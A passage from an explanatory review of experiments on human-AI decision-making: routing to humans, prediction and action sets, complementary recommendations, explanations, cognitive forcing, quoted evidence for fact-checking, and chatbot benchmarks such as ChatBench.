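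The human raters judged all the sentences, but the combined system used their answers only for the 280 on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so the accuracy of the whole system was

$$87.7 + \frac{280}{1{,}918}\,(71.3 - 60.5) \approx 89.3\%.$$

The gain was about 30 sentences. It was possible because the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. Above the threshold, the AI was right about 92% of the time.

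Jain and colleagues chose 62% because it was among the best thresholds for these same sentences, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI. When more practised raters later judged the same sentences, the same threshold gave 90.3%. This shows that the gain holds with new ratings, but not with new sentences. To test that, researchers would have to fix the threshold before collecting new sentences, and repeat the test for each new model, because 62% may mean something different for each one.

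Routing can also bring no gain on average, as on the tasks that Shi and colleagues used.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the AI's confidence ignores how good the person is. If the AI is 60% sure of an answer and the person has only a 50% chance of being right, the AI should keep the item. In learning to defer, designers train the router on past items for which they have both the correct answer and the person's answer. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the ideal rule, which is to send an item to the person when

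$$\Pr(\text{person right} \mid x) > \max_y \Pr(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is everything the system can observe about the item, and the right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer given $x$.

Designers can also train the AI to do well on the items the expert finds hard. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes this as a step beyond early systems, which only compared the two confidence estimates. It also points out that much of this work assumes the same expert is present in training and in use. Hospitals and companies change staff, so a test should include new people as well as new items.

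Good calibration isn't enough to make routing work. Suppose an AI gets 80% of items right and reports 80% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use its confidence to find the errors. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router of this kind is optimal only if its estimates are fine-grained enough to separate the items where the person is better from those where the AI is. But to track an expert that closely, the router may have to capture so much of the expert's knowledge that the expert is hardly needed.

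If the person has information that the system can't observe, even the best router may assign some cases to the less accurate of the two. Imagine two equally common groups of patients whose scans look alike to the system. In one group the medical history is revealing, and the doctor is right 95% of the time. In the other it isn't, and the doctor is right 55% of the time. The AI is right 80% of the time in both. Because the router can't distinguish the groups, it can only estimate the doctor's average accuracy on such scans, which is 75%. It therefore gives every case to the AI and scores 80%. Sending the first group to the doctor and the second to the AI would have scored 87.5%.

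### Narrowing the options with prediction sets

A system can limit the person's options instead of choosing who decides. In a classification task, it can show a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and require the person to pick one. To build the list, designers take items with known answers and find a cutoff for the AI's scores that would keep the correct answer on the list for, say, 95% of them. On a new item, the system shows every answer that passes the cutoff. The share of items allowed to lose their correct answer, here 5%, is called $\alpha$. With a smaller $\alpha$, the lists omit the right answer less often, but they are longer, and people find it harder to choose from them.

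In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people classify images with a system that gave them a list of possible answers. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when the system encouraged them to do so but let them give another answer.

In the strict version, when the list omits the right answer, everyone gets the item wrong, including people who knew it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts a case as harm if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. If the list omits the right answer on 5% of items, and people would have got half of those right alone, the harm rate is 2.5%, even if average accuracy goes up.

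Researchers can estimate this rate from people's unaided answers if they assume that removing wrong options never leads someone who would have answered correctly to answer incorrectly. Harm then occurs only when the list leaves out a correct answer that the person would have chosen unaided. The assumption is plausible, but nobody can verify it, because it compares what the same person would have done on the same item with and without the wrong options removed. The paper uses it to design systems that keep harm below a rate the designer sets, and finds a trade-off between harm and accuracy.

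### Action sets in a wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of a prediction set, which narrows the options for a single decision, to a series of decisions in which each affects the next. Participants played a game on a map of 100 forest tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile, and then the remaining fires could spread at random to healthy neighbouring tiles. The final score was the number of healthy tiles left.

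The AI was a neural network trained to play the game. On each turn, the system used it to narrow the player's options:

1. The AI rates every burning tile according to how good it would be to put that tile out, and the system rescales the ratings to lie between 0 and 1.
2. The system adds a small random boost to every rating except the highest.
3. It keeps the top-rated tile, along with every tile whose boosted rating is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the top.
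4. The other burning tiles fade on the screen, and the player picks one of those that remain.

Write $\tilde q(a)$ for the rescaled rating of action $a$, $a^*$ for the top-rated action and $W$ for the boost. The system keeps any other action $a$ if

$$\tilde q(a) + W \ge \tilde q(a^*) - \varepsilon.$$

Suppose four tiles have ratings of 1.00, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20. We can ignore the boost here, which is typically about 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the player chooses between the first two tiles. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the player can also choose the third. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the player can choose any tile, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ the AI in effect plays alone.

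The random boost makes a good $\varepsilon$ easier to find because the average result then changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$, so testing one value also gives information about nearby values. Without the boost, a tiny change in $\varepsilon$ could add or remove a tile on many turns. The search algorithm tests the middle of each half of the range, drops any part that does clearly worse than the best, splits what is left and repeats.

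In the study, 1,600 people played 16,000 games at settings from 0 to 1. At the best setting, around 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing freely and 2.31% better than the AI's. The reward was roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so these players lost about 30% fewer tiles than people playing freely and about 2% fewer than the AI. The map had 100 tiles, so their lead over the AI was at most two or three tiles per game.

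The AI alone always takes its top-rated action, so players could beat it only by sometimes choosing a different tile and doing better. They therefore contributed something, although they didn't have to judge how far to trust the AI.

Straitouri and colleagues note that their method should never do worse than the person or the AI alone, because its settings include both. For the same reason, the best observed setting will look at least as good as the AI even if people add nothing. Luck is a less likely explanation here, because several settings beat the AI and the difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.01$). A cleaner test would fix $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and run new games. The evidence comes from one simple game. The method also needs a list of separate actions, so it doesn't yet cover choices such as a drug dose.

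### Advice designed around what the person knows

An AI can also leave every option open but choose its advice to fill gaps in the person's knowledge. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this with 1,083 people, who each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Participants could see the job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Using either piece of information perfectly, but without the other, would give 76% correct decisions.

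McLaughlin and Spiess randomly assigned each participant to one of four algorithms or to no advice:

| Algorithm | Advises hiring | Advises against | No advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | all types | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | – | 76.2% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | – | 81.6% |
| Triage | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

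The predictive algorithm makes the most accurate recommendations possible from personality type alone. But people who used it did no better than if they had followed it every time. The complementary algorithm ignores engineers, because people can already see that engineers should be hired, and gives the best advice for everyone else. It therefore advises against hiring type-E applicants, even though at least half of them are good. Participants could overrule it for the engineers, and their decisions were 5.6 points more accurate than the best that either the person's or the algorithm's information allowed alone.

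The algorithm that is most accurate on its own may not be the best adviser, so a developer who compares only the algorithms' accuracy could choose the wrong one. McLaughlin and Spiess divide a team's result into what it would have been if people had followed all the advice, and the change due to how they actually responded. Developers can estimate the first part from existing records if these include the correct decisions and the decisions people made without help. The second part usually requires a trial of the new algorithm, because people may respond differently to the same recommendation when it comes from a different algorithm.

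A fully rational participant would have done best with complementary triage, getting 24 of 25 decisions right (96%). Real participants got 80.1% right with it, which was statistically indistinguishable from their accuracy with the simpler complementary version. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people do worse when advice is complicated.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. Participants could see a chart of the whole applicant pool and an explanation of their algorithm. About 35% of surveys ended at the first comprehension questions. This arrangement still depends on people knowing when to overrule the advice, but the study's design made that easy. A real employer would have to find out what information its managers have that the algorithm lacks.

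### Layers of advice in an inventory game

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* tested three arrangements for ordering stock. In the first, a conventional optimisation method calculated how much to order. A language model read that recommendation along with product descriptions and dates, and could change it. The person then saw the model's recommendation and reasoning, and placed the order. In the second, the person saw only the conventional method's recommendation. In the third, the language model placed the orders, and the person gave it written guidance every four rounds. The 69 participants played up to three games, each with a different arrangement.

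People who made the final decision with the language model's help scored 0.534 on a scale of normalised profit. Those who had only the conventional method's advice scored 0.466, and those who only gave guidance scored 0.464. The language model and the conventional method together, without a person, scored about 0.48. The paper reports a 10.2% gain over the best alternative.

The orders suggest how people helped. In one game, some deliveries never arrived, but the conventional method kept counting them as stock on the way. The language model sometimes made the same error, and people ordered more than it recommended. People also cut orders for a blazer in summer and raised them towards autumn.

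A better average doesn't show that anyone outperformed both the AI and their own score without it. Weaker players might simply copy the AI while stronger ones ignore it, and the team average would still beat both alternatives. To rule this out, the paper compares two distributions. $F_{\text{alone}}(t)$ is the share of people for whom the better of the AI's score and their own score without it is at most $t$, and $F_{\text{team}}(t)$ is the share whose score with the AI is at most $t$. Then

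$$\Pr(\text{a person beats both}) \ge \max_t \left[F_{\text{alone}}(t) - F_{\text{team}}(t)\right].$$

For example, if 70% of people would score at most 0.5 without working together with the AI but only 20% do when they work together, at least 50% must have gained. The estimated minimum share of people who gained was 60.5% in one game, 30.2% in another and 35.9% in the third.

These estimates are less reliable than they look, because the largest gap between two small samples is almost always above zero. With about 21 people in each group, chance alone could produce an average gap of up to 17 points. The first game's figure is well above that, but the other two are weaker evidence. The first game was also the only one in which the average individual gain was clearly positive.

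### Combining independent answers

Unlike a router, a rule that combines answers can use what only the person knows, because the person's answer reflects that knowledge. But someone has to answer every item. Nalisnick and colleagues warn against counting the same evidence twice. If a person and a model agree because they noticed the same thing, a rule that treats their answers as independent will produce overconfident predictions. When Nalisnick and colleagues combined people's answers with a model's on a set of images, the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined predictions.

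Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined answers to open-ended questions. They had 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians for 2,133 written cases, and asked five language models for their own lists. They first converted every diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that different names for one disease would count as the same answer. Each diagnosis scored 1 for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the source's accuracy. They ranked the diagnoses by total score. They learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

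The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding even one physician improved their result. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. A single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those, so a physician could add the diagnosis the model missed in roughly 10% to 20% of all cases. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones probably leave physicians less to add. The groups were also simulated, and it remains open whether the results carry over to real patients, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

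Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a simpler rule that needs no weights. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, the system accepts their answer, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The question is yes-or-no, so if people are right with probability $p$, the AI with probability $q$, and all errors are independent, the system's accuracy is

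$$pq + p^2(1-q) + (1-p)\,q\,p.$$

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a system that divides the work between people and the AI can beat the AI alone only if the people are right more than two thirds of the time. When people and the AI make mistakes on the same cases, the people usually need to be more accurate than that.

Berger and colleagues simulated the rule on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 points overall. Where people with AI advice had done worse than the AI alone, the rule narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

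The gain came mostly from siding with the AI more often. When a person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, advised people switched to its answer 34% of the time, while tiebreakers chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their right answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers gave the right answer only 47% of the time. Each group's two rates add up to 114% for advised people and 118% for tiebreakers, so tiebreakers were hardly better at telling good AI answers from bad ones. The rule did better because the AI was right in most disagreements. It would do worse with an AI that was usually wrong when people disagreed with it.

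It also uses more labour, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. A fairer comparison would give advised people a second opinion just as often. The simulated tiebreakers were people answering alone. Real tiebreakers might realise they see only disputed cases, which could change how they answer.

### How much choice to leave the person

One objection is that several of these systems raise accuracy by restricting or bypassing the person. Jain's system used only the AI's rating on 85% of the sentences, and people given a strict prediction set can't enter an answer they know is right if it isn't listed. The image experiment supports this objection, because people were less accurate when they could choose answers outside the list. A hospital that wants doctors to use their own judgment may therefore have to give up some accuracy.

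However, designers can measure the restriction and choose how much of it to accept. Ordinary advice can also influence people heavily, but nobody sets the amount of influence in advance. With these systems, the designer can publish the share of items that people handle, the value of $\varepsilon$ or the maximum rate of harm, and show how accuracy changes with each. In the wildfire game, players scored higher than the AI under several settings, so a designer could pick the one of these that left players the most choice instead of the one with the highest score.

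This answers only part of the objection, because $\varepsilon$ determines how many options remain, but not whether the differences between them matter or whether the person thinks about them. Also, the designer sets the restriction, and the user may have no say in it.

But a joint gain is sometimes possible without taking options away from people. Participants in the hiring experiment could overrule every recommendation, and the best arrangement in the inventory game gave people the final decision. Berger's rule is a mixed case because the first person answers every item without AI influence, but the AI and a colleague can then outvote them. Berger and colleagues suggest that working independently may protect people's skills, but they can't test this with their datasets of separate decisions.

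## Testing how help is shown to the person who decides

In many products, the user makes the final decision and can choose any answer, so the designer's main choice is what to show and when. An AI tool might give only its answer, or add its confidence, reasons or sources. It might also ask the user to think before showing the answer.

Researchers compare these forms of help by randomly assigning people to groups that differ only in what appears on the screen. The items, the AI's answers and the pay stay the same. One group gets no help, and another gets the plainest help a designer would seriously consider, usually the AI's answer and its confidence. Without the second group, researchers may credit an explanation for a gain that came from the answer shown with it.

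Each arm needs separate scores for the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong, because its average can rise even if people only became more willing to agree with the AI. A new form of help can change the two scores in several ways:

| Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | People agreed with the AI more |
| Lower | Higher | People agreed with the AI less |
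| Higher | The same or higher | People judged the advice better, or learned something useful |
| The same | The same | People ignored the new help |

Help that only makes people agree with the AI more often can do well in a trial with an accurate AI but badly in a trial with a weaker one.

### Explanations compared with plain confidence

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight such results and noted that in all of them the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. People could have improved just by following the AI more often, whether or not they understood the explanations.

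Bansal and colleagues chose items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give people a reason to use their own judgment. Participants classified 50 book reviews or 50 beer reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. On the reviews, the bonus started at 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it by accepting all of the AI's answers.

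Each arm had about 100 people. One worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and confidence. The remaining arms also saw one of these explanations:

- **The case for the AI's answer:** highlighted words in a review, or a short written argument for an LSAT answer.
- **The case for the top two answers:** the same, plus the case for the runner-up.
- **An adaptive explanation:** the case for the runner-up appeared only when the AI was less confident.

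Every assisted group was more accurate on average than either the AI or people working alone, but no explanation clearly improved on showing only the AI's confidence. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the reasons for its answer. To test higher-quality explanations, one of the researchers chose the highlights, but these made no clear difference either.

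On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, seeing an explanation supporting the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, seeing the explanation raised accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most participants could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews, and they learned after each review whether their own answer was right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

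On each set of reviews, the adaptive explanation showed the case for the runner-up on seven of the AI's eight errors and on only 18 of its 42 correct answers. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. They still had to work out which of the AI's uncertain answers were wrong.

Participants' opinions favored a different design, though it was no more accurate. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with the researcher's highlights found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

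The experiment can't show how much the confidence score itself contributed, because every assisted group saw one. Some participants did use the score in a simple rule, such as accepting any answer above 85%. That rule works only if the AI is rarely wrong when its confidence is high.

### How much of the possible gain people realised

Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the experiment by pooling the assisted groups and separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They compared the result with the oracle ceiling, which assumes a perfect choice between the person's answer and the AI's.

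| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from working alone, AI right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change from working alone, AI wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |
| Better of person and AI alone | 87.7% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Team | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Ceiling | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of possible gain realised | 38% | 36% | 21% |

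The AI was wrong on 23 items across the three tasks, and on every one of them assisted people were less accurate than people working alone. When Riedl and Weidmann accounted for the choice of items, this harm remained clear on all three tasks, but the teams' lead over the AI on the LSAT questions did not.

They also found that people differed widely in how readily they deferred to the AI. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people differed in this almost as much as in their general accuracy. A ranking of users by their scores with one AI could therefore change if they used an AI that makes more mistakes, because the most deferential users' scores would fall the most.

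### When checking is worth the effort

Explanations often fail partly because checking them can take as much work as doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain, and sometimes choose to accept the AI's answer unchecked.

A simple version of the choice can be written down. If the AI is right with probability $q$, a correct answer is worth $b$ to the user, and checking costs $c$ in time and effort, then checking pays when

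$$(1-q)\,b > c.$$

If checking always catches the AI's errors and leads to the right answer, checking an AI that is right 80% of the time is worth 10 cents per answer when a correct answer earns 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents when it earns one cent. If the AI's accuracy rises to 98%, the value of the 10-cent check falls to one cent. Users may then sensibly stop checking, and a larger share of the AI's remaining errors will go uncorrected.

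Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it suggested. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. The path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to check than a highlighted path, and people who got them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation.

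An even easier explanation turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Raising the payment for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

The mazes suited explanations unusually well because every wrong path included something visibly impossible. But a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, and the user may need to know the subject to find the flaw. The result therefore supports explanations that make errors easy to see, and many written explanations don't.

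### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also require users to think before accepting an answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave suggestions and explanations. One design made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only when they clicked a button.

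The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to think made them much better at resisting wrong suggestions, but it also made them more sceptical of good ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, they were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the explanation at once. On the cases the AI got wrong, people who were forced to think still did far worse than people who had no AI.

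Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but these differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted or liked their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose between designs by user ratings could easily pick one that leads to more overreliance.

The benefit may also depend on how much people enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both high and low scorers on this trait identify the ingredient. But it clearly helped only the high scorers with the harder task of getting both the ingredient and its replacement right.

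Later tests with language models suggest that the wording of the question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people complete writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and some did neither.

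The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. Yet people found the questions about changing a step more helpful.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with low need for cognition. The paper also cites a test of partial AI solutions, which leave some of the work to the user. These partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

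*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decision-making, notes that forcing can worsen the tendency to defer to machines. It mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who may stop paying attention to warnings that appear too often. Most of these experiments last less than an hour, so they can't show whether people still answer the questions thoughtfully after seeing them every day for months.

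### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also do the research and leave the conclusion to the user. In their routing study, Jain and colleagues raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% by sending human raters the 280 cases where the AI was least confident. The AI was right in only 60.5% of those cases. They then tested what to show the raters in them.

To check a sentence, the AI split it into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers could show or hide each part. They set up ten groups with no overlap and an average of 72 people in each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw the following:

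- search results only
- search results and the quotations the AI had selected
- one of six combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, with the search results and quotations included whenever the reasoning was
- a debate, in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences. The scores are for individual raters, not majority votes.

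| Shown to the rater | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in the row and the AI's accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but it hurt them when the AI was wrong, which cancelled most of the gain. With quotations alone, raters improved where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. The quotations could still be useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

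Showing raters only the AI's verdict and confidence also made them clearly less accurate when the AI was wrong. The debate and the search results alone didn't help raters when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Raters may have ignored the debate, which had twice as much text as any other form of help. Every form of help slowed raters down, and search results alone slowed them the most.

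The evidence for quotations is promising but not strong. Quotations were the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy, with a p-value of 0.023. In nine independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. The sentences also date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the assistant used Gemini 1.5 Pro. A newer AI would probably leave fewer and different errors for people to catch.

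Quotations may work differently when the AI's answer is already on the screen. The dermatology physicians described earlier saw both the quotations and the answer, and they accepted most of the wrong answers that a citation seemed to support.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) also gave people both a verdict and its sources. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims and could read the two documents a language model had used to judge each one. They could use the model's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

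| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the three groups could be due to chance. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. An explanation may therefore replace some reading, even if it doesn't change the decision.

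Warren and colleagues think that easy access to the documents helped people judge the model's verdicts critically. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every group had the documents. The study measured how much people relied on the AI, but not whether a person and the AI together did better than either alone. No group worked without the AI, and researchers can't score a request for more research as right or wrong.

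### What changed as raters gained experience

Jain and colleagues next collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations, so they could take a majority vote. On the 280 sentences, the vote was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted raters in the original routing study. Using the assisted vote for those sentences raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

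However, this comparison can't separate the effect of the quotations from the effect of experience, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again and no unassisted group worked alongside them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the high score.

A third round, with a new unassisted group, suggests that it did. Individual raters in this group were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing with their majority vote gave 90.3% overall, compared with 90.5% when the votes came from people who saw quotations, so the benefit of the quotations had almost disappeared.

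Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop. The AI was right only 60.5% of the time, so the more accurate raters became on their own, the more accuracy they could lose by following it.

The improvement probably came from practice, but the researchers did not compare the same people before and after, and some less accurate raters may have dropped out. A better test would follow the same users over time and keep some of them unassisted throughout.

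Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make people check more carefully, as it had in the mazes. They doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

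The bonus may have failed because raters had to reach a threshold to earn it, whereas the maze experiment paid for each correct answer. Or the raters may have been willing to check but unable to find the error, since a flaw in an argument about a factual claim may be less obvious than a maze path that crosses a wall.

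## Testing assistants that users talk with or delegate to

In the tests described so far, the AI has one answer to each item, which researchers can score before any user sees it. But a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types. A model that could solve a maths problem may get it wrong if the user leaves out a number, and a model that fails at first may get the right answer after a good follow-up question. To score the AI alone, researchers therefore have to choose a prompt, and that choice can change the score a lot.

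*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is a dataset of people answering questions alone and with a chatbot. It uses 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark for language models. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They were randomly assigned to answer each of the nine alone first or to go straight to the chatbot. They earned 10 cents per correct answer. They couldn't copy and paste the questions, so they had to retype them or use their own words.

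Riedl and Weidmann analysed the answers of 667 of these people. Alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. On these figures, people working with either AI did better than people alone or that AI alone.

### Which AI-alone score to use

The scores of 71% and 39% come from a prompt that gave the models five worked examples and required them to reply with a single letter, which left no room to work through a problem. Chang and colleagues also tested the models with just the question and its options, let them answer at any length, and had GPT-4o pick out the final answer. The averages below are calculated from their results for each subject, counting every question equally.

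| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, single letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| Team, person answers first | 78% | 73% |
| Team, person goes straight to the AI | 78% | 69% |

People using GPT-4o scored about seven points above the first AI-alone score and about nine points below the second. The second is the better baseline because it is roughly the score a user would get by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. GPT-4o augmented its users, but by that standard the teams did not achieve complementarity.

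People with Llama did better on average than either alone, even against the free-text score, but this varied by subject. On moral questions, people alone scored 79%, Llama alone 49%, and people with Llama 72% to 74%. In the other subjects, the accuracy of people with Llama was statistically indistinguishable from that of Llama alone. Giving the moral questions to people and the rest to Llama would have scored about 70%, so talking with Llama improved on this simple division of the work by little or nothing.

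The choice of model also mattered less when people used the chatbots. Averaged over the five sets of questions, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models answered on their own in free text. The lead shrank to nine points when people went straight to the chatbot and to five when they answered first themselves. A company that chose between the two models on the benchmark alone would have overestimated how much its users would gain from having GPT-4o instead of Llama.

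### Separating solo and collaborative ability

An average gain doesn't show whether some people are better than others at working with an AI. To find out, Riedl and Weidmann fitted a statistical model that estimates two abilities for each person.

1. Each question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and each person $i$ has a solo ability $\theta_i$. The chance of a correct unaided answer depends on the difference between them. It is 50% if they are equal, 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher.
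2. Each person also has a collaborative ability $\kappa_i$, which covers both their skill at using the AI and the help it gives.
3. The AI makes some questions easier than others, so each question's difficulty shifts by $\gamma_j$ when people have the AI.

In symbols,

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} \operatorname{logit}^{-1}(\theta_i - \beta_j) & \text{working alone} \\ \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(\kappa_i - (\beta_j + \gamma_j)\big) & \text{working with the AI.} \end{cases}$$

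The difference $\kappa_i - \theta_i$ is the person's boost from the AI. Riedl and Weidmann measure the resulting gains of 24 and 16 points against the person alone and call them "synergy", but the more usual term in this field is "augmentation".

The model with separate abilities for working alone and working with a chatbot predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so the people who did best alone were not always the best with a chatbot. The correlation was 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone instead of three, which suggests that imprecise measurement makes the abilities look more distinct than they are. With so few unaided answers per person, the model can describe differences across the group but can't reliably rank individuals.

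People with low ability when working alone gained the most, and the variance in ability was 59% smaller with the AI than without it. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because someone who already gets most questions right has little room to improve.

### Whether users only copied the chatbot

Riedl and Weidmann found that people working with an AI improved even on questions the AI alone got right no more than half the time, though by less than on the others. This suggests that not all the gain came from adopting the AI's answers, since doing so would not help with questions the AI can't solve. People who did well on the questions the AI often got wrong also tended to do well on the rest.

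However, they sorted the questions by the chatbot's scores when it answered with a single letter. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o got 49% right this way and 85% in free text. The chatbot may therefore have easily solved many of the "unsolvable" questions in conversation, and users could have copied its answers.

The same problem affects their test of selective reliance. Among people who answered first, RAIR and RSR added up to 147%, above the 100% of indiscriminate reliance. But an AI answer again counted as "wrong" if the model usually failed with the single-letter prompt, whatever answer the user actually saw. Some people who seemed to resist bad advice may therefore have received good advice that agreed with them. This problem also weakens the contrast that Riedl and Weidmann draw with Bansal's experiment, where the advice was fixed and the researchers knew exactly what users had seen.

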